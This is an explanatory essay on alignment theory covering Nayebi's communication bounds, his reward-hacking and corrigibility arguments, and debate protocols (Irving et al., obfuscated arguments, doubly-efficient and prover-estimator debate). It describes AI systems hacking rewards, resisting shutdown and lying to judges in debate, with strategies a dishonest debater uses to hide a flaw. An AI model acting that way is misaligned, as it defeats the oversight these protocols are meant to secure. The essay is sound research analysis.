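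In the example with three objectives, 2²⁰ states and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about 3.5 billion messages, of which only about 13 million depend on the number of states. Nayebi says that, for the restricted class of protocols, his upper and lower bounds match closely up to an additive polynomial term. In this example, that term is nearly all of the upper bound, which is more than 500 times the restricted lower bound. The two bounds are close only when D is much larger.

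The lemma also has a problem. Nayebi's proof relies on the idea that if two agents disagree, one will eventually receive a message that surprises it. This is true if they have a common prior, but it can fail without one. Suppose Alice and Rob have no private information and start with different beliefs about whether a file has a backup. Alice expects a score of 0.2 and Rob expects 0.8. Alice would send 0.2 in every state, so her message rules nothing out, and the same is true of Rob's. They can repeat these numbers forever without changing their minds.

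The guarantee therefore also seems to require that the agents together have enough information to settle the matter. This condition is important for alignment because people sometimes disagree even when they know all the same facts. The lower bounds don't rely on this lemma.

### Agents with limited computing power

The agents described so far can calculate any expectation instantly. In a separate theorem, Nayebi considers agents who can only score individual states and draw samples from one another's beliefs. He also adds random noise to their messages as a simple model of intentions that are hard to read. The proof doesn't work for every kind of noise. For example, uniform noise isn't enough to ensure that the agents agree.

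These agents have to use sampling to estimate what the others would expect. Each agent imagines possible states, then what another agent might say in each of them, and then the possible replies. This produces a tree with a new level for each message. At ε = 0.01, the theorem requires at least 4,000 branches at every point, so ten levels would need about 10³⁶ samples.

The time this takes can grow exponentially with N²D, and another part of the bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of objectives. D often grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the total time could be doubly exponential in that length.

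Nayebi illustrates how much computation agreement can require with two agents who have a common prior and only one objective. They need to agree within 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.5, which is a very low standard. He also requires that an observer find it hard to distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The formula gives a number of operations with about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe, about 5 × 10⁷⁹, has 80 digits.

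This figure indicates how much computation the simulation could take, but it is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might avoid most of that computation. Nayebi would need a lower bound to conclude that limited agents can't agree with little computation. He uses the figure to show how powerful unlimited Bayesian agents are, and to argue that limits on even these agents deserve attention.

### Rare states and reward hacking

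One proven lower bound applies to agents who sample. For any protocol that uses a sampling tree, there are two agents with prior distance at least ν for whom the protocol must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message. If a state has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, a million samples still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

Nayebi then chooses priors that differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, which makes the number of samples grow as eᴰ. With 100 states, that is about 10⁴³ samples. This growth depends heavily on his choice of priors. If 2²⁰ states were all equally likely, an agent would typically see them all within about 15 million samples.

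It is also unclear how often agents would need to find such a state. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a state with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ has almost no effect on an average score. Two agents who disagree only about that state already agree to within any reasonable ε. The bound matters more when an objective specifically concerns rare events, such as catastrophic failures, and Nayebi says his framework can represent such objectives.

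In slides for a June 2026 talk on *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, he concludes from the result that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. He argues that developers can check only a finite number of cases, so they will miss some rare states in which the reward is wrong.

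The theorem supports the claim that samplers will miss rare states, but the rest is interpretation. A reward model (the part of a training system that scores behaviour) might still correctly score a state it has never seen by applying a general rule it learned from other states. The AI system would also have to find the states with wrong scores and have some reason to exploit them. The theorem doesn't include a system that seeks out reward.

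A capable system that searches for ways to raise its score could make matters worse than the sampling argument suggests, because it may often reach states that almost never appear in random samples. This possibility is a good reason to worry about reward hacking, and Nayebi's emphasis on rare, harmful states reflects it, but his theorem doesn't prove that such states become common.

Nayebi also cites the restricted lower bound as evidence that reward hacking is inevitable even for agents with unlimited computing power. The bound gives the number of bits required, which was 6.3 million in the example, or less than a megabyte. A large requirement may lead developers to cut corners, but it doesn't make failure inevitable for those who can meet it.

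### The reply to critics and the practical advice

One objection is that neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesian reasoners. Nayebi replies that what is hard for ideal agents will be harder still for real ones. That may not hold in practice, but it is a reasonable defence of the lower bound that covers every protocol. It is a weaker defence of the bound for restricted protocols, since real agents might not follow the restrictions.

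In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a talk at an AISI conference, Nayebi (2025) recommends reducing the quantities that make agreement resource-intensive and choosing a small set of values for each setting. A coding agent's objectives, for instance, need not cover all of ethics. He is sceptical of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further, because he doubts that people's values would converge. He also argues that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't avoid the problem, because a faster connection would let people send more bits per second but wouldn't reduce the number of bits they need to send.

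To handle large numbers of states, he suggests either reducing them, for example by passing a model's outputs through a classifier, or concentrating oversight on the states where failure would do the most harm. Developers could search for these states with adversarial tests and set stricter ε and δ for them than for ordinary cases. He prefers tests in which the agent acts over many steps, such as one that gives it a chance to break out of a virtual machine, because a single question and answer reveals less about its behavior.

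This advice is sensible even if some of the bounds are weaker than they look. Developers have limited time to check a model, and spending it on dangerous cases is likely to prevent more harm than spending it on random ones. But the theorems don't identify the dangerous cases, so developers still have to work out where a new system might do serious harm, and they could overlook a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

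### Corrigibility as a small set of objectives

Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a small set of values. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by people, doesn't manipulate them, passes these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise does its task. People who disagree about ethics might still agree that they want to be able to switch a system off.

If a single reward covers everything an agent does, a large enough reward for its task can outweigh a fixed penalty for resisting shutdown. To address this well-known problem, Nayebi's follow-up paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions with large or irreversible side effects, and pursuing the task.

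The strict order works because the task reward has a maximum. If the agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and loses at least 10 for disabling the switch, disabling it is never worthwhile. Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between the priorities, corrigible behaviour is optimal whatever strategy the person follows in a formal game where a person can switch off an AI assistant and neither player sees everything. The proof doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since an agent that defers to a careless overseer may let them make a harmful mistake.

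Five objectives would keep M small, and with two agents and ε = 0.01, the general lower bound is only about 130 bits. But a low lower bound doesn't show that agreement takes little communication, and the agent could still have to apply each objective correctly in an enormous number of states.

In the follow-up, Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will remain safe forever. Auditors can still check behaviour over a limited number of steps in a reasonable time, and he recommends that they do so repeatedly.

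Building such an agent requires approximations. Nayebi suggests that the agent should wait for approval by default. Because constant waiting would annoy users, he adds that developers could train a classifier to recognise actions that don't need approval. The agent would then depend on the classifier being right. He leaves open whether developers can collect enough data for an agent to learn the safety objectives reliably, and whether it would still perform well on the tasks people want it to do.

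## Debate between AI systems with unlimited computation

Nayebi's agents face no adversary, so his bounds concern only how much they must communicate. Designers of debate protocols assume that an AI system might lie, and they look for rules under which a lying system loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the basic version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

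People can supervise some tasks they can't do themselves. Someone who couldn't make a simulated robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. But an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but the person would then have to judge whether an alleged flaw is real. That might require a reply from the first system. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the person judging it can decide.

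Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters pursue only the point the decision depends on, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

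The possible arguments about holidays form an enormous branching tree, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is informative if both debaters are strong, since a debater with a better reply would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate professional moves in Go can watch two professionals play and count the score at the end.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors regard this as an empirical question about people, but they can prove a version of it if an algorithm replaces the human judge.

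### Why optimal play decides PSPACE

The judge is an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, while the debaters may use unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements.

Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables in the formula "x or y is true, and z differs from y". Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. She claims that she can make the formula true whatever Bob chooses. In logical notation, her claim begins ∃x∀y∃z: there exists an x such that, for every y, there exists a z that makes the formula true. Alice moves at each "there exists" and Bob at each "for every".

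Alice sets x to true. If Bob sets y to true, she sets z to false, and if he sets y to false, she sets z to true. The formula is true either way, so her claim was correct. She had to play well, though, because if she had set x to false, Bob could have won by setting y to false.

Now suppose Alice makes the same claim about the formula "z differs from y, and z equals x". If she sets x to true, Bob sets y to true, and z would have to be both false and true. If she sets x to false, Bob sets y to false, and z would again have to be both. Bob can defeat her claim whatever she does, so the claim is false.

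In each debate, the judge only has to put three values into a formula and check the result. With three variables, the judge could try all eight combinations. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but a debate takes only 100 moves and one check.

The range of problems that debate can solve grows with the number of moves. With no moves, the judge answers alone, which covers the problems in P. One move lets Alice offer a witness, which covers NP. A second move lets Bob attack what she offers, and each further move adds another level of difficulty. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, because a standard theorem shows that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula with alternating quantifiers, the "there exists" and "for every" in Alice's claim.

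Counting primes is a more concrete example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and this one test, rather than count all the primes.

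IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can cover the same problems as debate, but its protocol translates the whole computation into algebra, so every step must have a known mathematical form. Nobody can write equations for a step like "ask a person whether this paragraph is misleading". A second debater avoids this problem by leading the judge to the disputed step, where the judge can ask the person.

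Irving and his co-authors call their complexity results "analogies only", since they don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge can correctly reward answers far too hard for the judge to find or check alone.

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when two search programs that could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

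The dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could win by convincing the judge of any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, which makes it much easier for an honest debater to win here than in a debate in ordinary language.

### Ranking proposals by complexity class

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same kind of analysis to other alignment proposals. It models the person as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that the AI model does perfectly at whatever its training rewards, however much computation that takes. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy that makes any such model give the right answers. The table follows the corrected list from Hubinger's later *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

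| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitation of a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | "Yes" answers have a witness that a machine can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
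| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Amplification and market making with pointers |

In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI system with help from AI systems they have already trained. Market making uses one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to find arguments that change the prediction. A pointer is a reference to a text that may be too long for the person to read in full. Cross-examination lets a debater question copies of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. Since the copies can't coordinate, a liar must either settle the details of a story in advance or risk contradicting itself.

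A model that perfectly imitates a person can do only what that person can do, while the other proposals on the list can in principle reward correct answers to much harder questions.

The order of those other proposals is less informative. Hubinger's results are lower bounds on what each proposal can access, so a proposal may be low on the list only because nobody has found a better proof. Amplification and recursive reward modelling moved from PSPACE to EXP in six days although neither proposal had changed. Amplification moves again, from EXP to R, if its messages can contain pointers. R contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer program can solve, and pointers, which are a convention for referring to long texts, seem unlikely to make that much practical difference.

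The proof for amplification also depends heavily on the model being perfect. The person must work out what a Turing machine's memory contains at some place after i steps. She asks the model about a few places after i − 1 steps, then applies the machine's rule once. The step number can be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits, so she can write it down. The final answer is right if all the earlier ones are, but the strategy does not catch errors. If each answer in a chain of a million had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in the chain.

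A reader of Hubinger's first post argued that, at least in practice, we can't build machines that solve problems outside P. If so, nobody can build the perfect models that the ranking assumes, and a safety argument about those models doesn't cover the ones we can build. P is also a poor description of what people can do, according to another comment. A person can solve any instance of a certain NP-complete logic problem with fewer than ten clauses, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

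Two proposals in the same complexity class can also need very different numbers of steps. Irving and colleagues observe that a debate can find the best holiday in two moves if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in something like a knockout tournament, with more rounds as the number of destinations grows.

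### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem allows the judge polynomial time, which could still mean reading a very long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the debate the judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the input and the debate together, and still be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well.

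Their main technique is also called cross-examination, although it doesn't involve copies of a debater. One debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single mistake. Suppose the computation is a circuit, a network of a million simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice says the circuit's output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes a million bits. Bob then names one gate, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

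The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. He also wins if he named the final gate and Alice wrote a 1 there, because she has then conceded. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the circuit's output is 0, Alice can write the correct value for every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the output is 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one of her gate values must be wrong. The first gate with a wrong value has correct inputs and an incorrect output, and Bob names it. The same argument works for any known circuit, so the judge never needs more than log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

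Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length.

The proof that O(log n) bits are enough starts with an ordinary debate. The judge's verdict is a polynomial-sized computation on what the debaters wrote, so Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can name a step in it. The judge then checks that one step instead of reading the debate. In the other direction, if a judge reads only O(log n) bits, there are only polynomially many places she might ever look. The debate can therefore be cut to polynomial length, and her rule for choosing where to look fits into a table that serves as the hint.

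No judge can do much better. Each bit she reads can at most double the number of places that might affect her verdict, so if a function depends on all n input bits, she must read at least log₂(n) bits to decide it, or 20 bits for a million-bit input. A judge who chooses at random where to look and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time can save at most about three bits.

It would also be hard to prove that some natural problem requires much more. According to the paper, if a problem in NP needed log₂(n) + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound its authors know for any explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, and improving it is a famously difficult problem in complexity theory.

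The paper concludes that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is too strong, because O(log n) leaves out a constant factor. If the judge's verdict requires a circuit with n² gates, the paper's method uses 43 bits, and for n³ gates it uses 63. The judge still reads very little, but the amount depends on the problem.

The theorems assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption makes little difference for the million-gate circuit, since Alice and Bob can each run the circuit and compare the values. It is much more important for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where the debaters may have to find winning moves in a game with exponentially many lines of play. The judge has little to read because the debaters do that search.

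The protocol also requires everyone to know the circuit that represents the judge's verdict, and nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen et al. list this as an open problem, along with how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computation.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how one debater argued honestly for the right answer to a physics problem while the other defended a wrong one. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge, who was not an expert, had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

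Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore introduced a stricter format in which each argument consisted of a few short claims, the next round dealt with one disputed claim, and the outcome of the last round decided the debate.

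Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but water spills out only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. When the honest debater attacked either step, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

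To prevent this, the team devised a way for debaters to question earlier copies of their opponents. An honest debater could ask a copy what "the iceberg" meant, then attack whichever step that meaning made false. Since nobody can copy a person, the human debaters approximated this by returning to an earlier point in the debate whenever one of them gave an answer the other hadn't expected.

The team had no such remedy for another problem, which came up when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that it squirts further from one. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

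In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could apparently construct arguments like this for every physics problem they had been studying. They called them obfuscated arguments, the obstacle that AISI later named in its agenda. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps are wrong.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal either factor. The honest debater therefore knows that some prime factor lies below the number's square root. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the dishonest debater denies this by splitting the range below the square root at a point X, chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side. He then makes two claims:

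- No prime factor lies below X.
- No prime factor lies between X and the square root.

One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If she could always tell, she could keep splitting the range and find the factor after about a thousand answers. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so she has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the part she chose in the same way, and the honest debater guesses again. After 20 rounds, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the false claim every time. Otherwise, the judge examines a small range that contains no factor and rules for the dishonest debater.

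This debate has the same structure as the one about counting primes, which Bob won because he could work out which half of Alice's count was wrong. The 2018 guarantee requires someone who can always work out which half is wrong. It fails here because the honest debater can't, even though she knows her answer is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool judges. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so her failure to find the factor means little. But they give a general recipe that leaves no such obvious sign that the flaw is hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the liar chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is. The liar can split each of these in the same way. After ten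 rounds there are 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

If a judge rejected long arguments whenever the opponent insisted that they contained a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat long honest arguments in the same way. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the researchers had written out around 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a single claim to favour the honest side. Even that might not be enough, because 100 independent claims that each have a 99 per cent chance of being true have only a 37 per cent chance of all being true.

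Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only answers in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can use random bits and has a small chance of error. This means the whole argument must be short enough for the debaters to write out. But then a program could check every step, and debate would lose the advantage of following only one path through an enormous argument.

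This would exclude much of what an expert knows. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system that had learned from far more examples could have the same difficulty.

The evidence for the problem consists of examples. The researchers had given up statistical comparisons so that they could revise the rules quickly, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore don't show how often a liar would succeed this way, but people did construct such arguments about ordinary physics, where the theory of factoring plays no part, and an AI system might be better at it.

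A judge can still safely trust some long arguments. If a conclusion could be false only when at least 5 per cent of the steps were wrong, a judge who checked 100 steps at random would find an error in an argument for a false conclusion more than 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could identify a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without an explicit argument. Designers of later debate protocols have pursued the first approach.

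## Debate between AI systems with limited computation

The 2018 guarantee for debate assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, however much computation that takes. Real AI systems can't always do this, and a dishonest debater can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard to find. Researchers have since designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, but these protocols accept fewer kinds of argument.

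### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with the task of drafting a contract. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Checking whether a passage means what it should takes human judgment, but developers can't pay a lawyer to read an entire contract every time a model produces one in training.

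A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the debaters. The honest debater must be able to win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The judge can consult an oracle that represents human judgment, ideally a fixed number of times regardless of how long the task is.

During training, the debaters predict what a person would say about each passage, and real people answer only the judge's questions. After training, no person takes part. Developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

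The main protocol works like the debate about the million-gate circuit, except that Alice writes down the answer she expects from a person wherever the task needs human judgment. Bob repeats the work and names a step that Alice got wrong. The judge can check that step by asking a person at most one question.

If Alice needs little memory, she can describe the state of her work at the halfway point instead of writing everything out at once, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the remaining steps, as in the debate about counting primes, and 17 rounds are enough to narrow 100,000 steps down to one.

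Obfuscation doesn't help a liar here, because Bob can check every step himself. But this requires the whole argument to be short enough to write out, which is the limit Barnes and Christiano had identified. Alice can still propose her own solution to a problem, but she has to justify it with steps that a person could check, given enough time.

This requirement is demanding. For example, a programming system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also assume that debaters can predict human judgment very accurately on any question, and acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems.

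### Why the judge needs a second debater

The protocol behind IP = PSPACE needs only one prover, but it doesn't work for a computation with a step that consults a person. The judge turns the computation into polynomials and tests them at random values, most of which don't correspond to any real step. She can represent "x and y" as x times y and calculate the result at x = 7. But a person can only say whether actual passages of a contract, such as passage 3 or passage 4, are objectionable, and can't answer for a value in between.

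A different proof wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose Alice claims that a person would object to an even number of a contract's 1,000 passages. If the true number is odd, she can make the total appear even by lying about one passage. A judge who asks a person about ten passages has a 1 per cent chance of finding the lie. Bob can name the passage, so the judge needs to ask about only that one.

A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not, since complexity theorists had shown by 1994 that it is false for some oracles. As Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have since proved that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle.

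### When people disagree

Two lawyers may disagree about a passage, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also consider an oracle that answers yes to each question with some probability. Alice then has to state this probability at each step.

Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out because she thinks three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges that estimate, the judge asks many people about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

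If Bob doesn't challenge Alice's probability, the debate needs a yes or no answer before it can continue, and neither debater should be able to choose it. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is below Alice's probability. Because neither can adjust their number to the other's, the result is random as long as one of them is honest.

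Alice could still reverse the result by shifting each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, because the shifts add up and nobody is likely to notice any one of them. The theorem therefore assumes that a small shift in people's answers changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, so for a task with a million steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000.

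Even that can take a lot of human effort. With the constants in the published protocol, a judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one challenge when K is 1. Theorists often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so a more careful analysis might greatly reduce the number. The protocol also guarantees that the honest debater wins only 60 per cent of the time, although repeating the debate raises that figure.

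### Letting the second debater be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's role so that Alice does not have to write out her whole argument. The first version was published in June 2025, and the description here follows the corrected version of 23 July 2026.

Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely he thinks each combination of true and false subclaims is. He doesn't have to find a false one. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, Bob estimates the new parts, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

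In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also receives a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob agrees with her first answer. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

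In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range below the square root into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. The one factor is equally likely to be in any of them, so in the original debate Bob would have to guess which part contains it.

Here he can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. This is consistent with his view that Alice's overall claim is false. If Alice bets that the 90 per cent probability he gives a subclaim of being true is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She can't tell which subclaim is false either, so her average gain is zero.

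The soundness theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. It shows that Bob has a strategy that limits her average score roughly in proportion to how often she answers correctly. If she answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, she gets at most about 80 per cent of the score guaranteed to a prover who is always right and argues well.

Bob can do this without knowing the truth, because his estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't profit by betting against them. To construct such a Bob, the proof starts with equal probabilities and adjusts them whenever a bet would make Alice a profit, until no such bet is left. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. So the proof shows that an efficient Bob exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find him.

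Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That term is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the debate is efficient only if Alice splits her argument into very few subclaims at a time.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence as an honest one. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob says her claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and gives each a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of his estimates.

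This looks just like the factoring debate to the judge. In both, Bob says there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can't show that any one of his estimates is far off. The protocol can't accept the true argument without also accepting the false one, so it rejects both.

An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims to be right, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

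Now suppose Alice claims that most studies show a drug works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the positive ones, would have to be wrong. Bob can't be certain that the majority is wrong unless he gives the positive studies, on average, at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, Alice can easily exploit an error that large. In this example, ρ is 4.

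The scoring therefore multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob's estimate for the main claim is off by 40 percentage points. Unless he contradicts himself, his estimate for at least one subclaim must be off by 10 points or more. With the stakes four times as high, those 10 points are worth as much to Alice as the original 40. Bob therefore can't hide his error by spreading it over the subclaims, and a human judgment exposes it in the last round.

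According to the completeness theorem, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate, even if Bob has unlimited computation. This holds if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and every step is ρ-stable.

The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, Alice may lose when she is right, but the soundness theorem still holds, so on average a liar can't gain from an unstable argument. Developers don't have to know beforehand whether a task has stable arguments, because if Alice can't find any, her average score will stay below a known threshold.

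The theorem about the outcome of training has stricter requirements. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses his best response. If ρ is 4 and the debate has depth 3, the guarantee that Alice answers 95 per cent of questions correctly holds only if stability fails on at most 1 question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions where she can't answer all the subclaims.

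Many good arguments are unstable. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. AISI expects most practical tasks to include at least one unstable step. For example, if Alice begins by restating a vague question more precisely and gets that wrong, the rest of her argument will be about the wrong question.

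### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

The original definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong. The two probabilities can be very different. If Bob says that exactly one of 100 subclaims is false, each has a marginal probability of 1 per cent. But if the first 99 turn out to be true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is 100 per cent.

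Bob's estimates therefore look badly wrong by the conditional measure. But Alice challenges one subclaim at a time and bets against its marginal probability, which is off by only one point. A definition that doesn't account for this can't guarantee that she can catch him.

The corrected condition seems harder to satisfy, since small conditional errors imply small marginal errors but not the reverse. If so, the theorem now covers fewer arguments. But the corrected condition allows for errors that occur together. If many of the drug studies used the same faulty instrument, they could all be wrong at once, and the figure of 4 already accounts for this.

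The mistake went uncorrected for about 13 months. In that time, AISI published a list of open problems that used the faulty definition, although one of its questions was whether a better definition existed. A safety case based on the theorem would have had a gap that testing the model might never have revealed.

This is a good reason to treat a new proof as provisional until other specialists have worked through it. Formal checking can help too. The 2023 team used Lean to verify their theorem about judges who answer at random, with slightly different details and constants. But Lean can check only that a theorem follows from its definitions, not whether real arguments are stable in the sense the theorem requires.

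### Checking a subclaim at random

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol based on the corrected idea of stability. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she now says whether each one is true. Her answers must support the main claim under a rule everyone accepted at the start, such as a majority vote.

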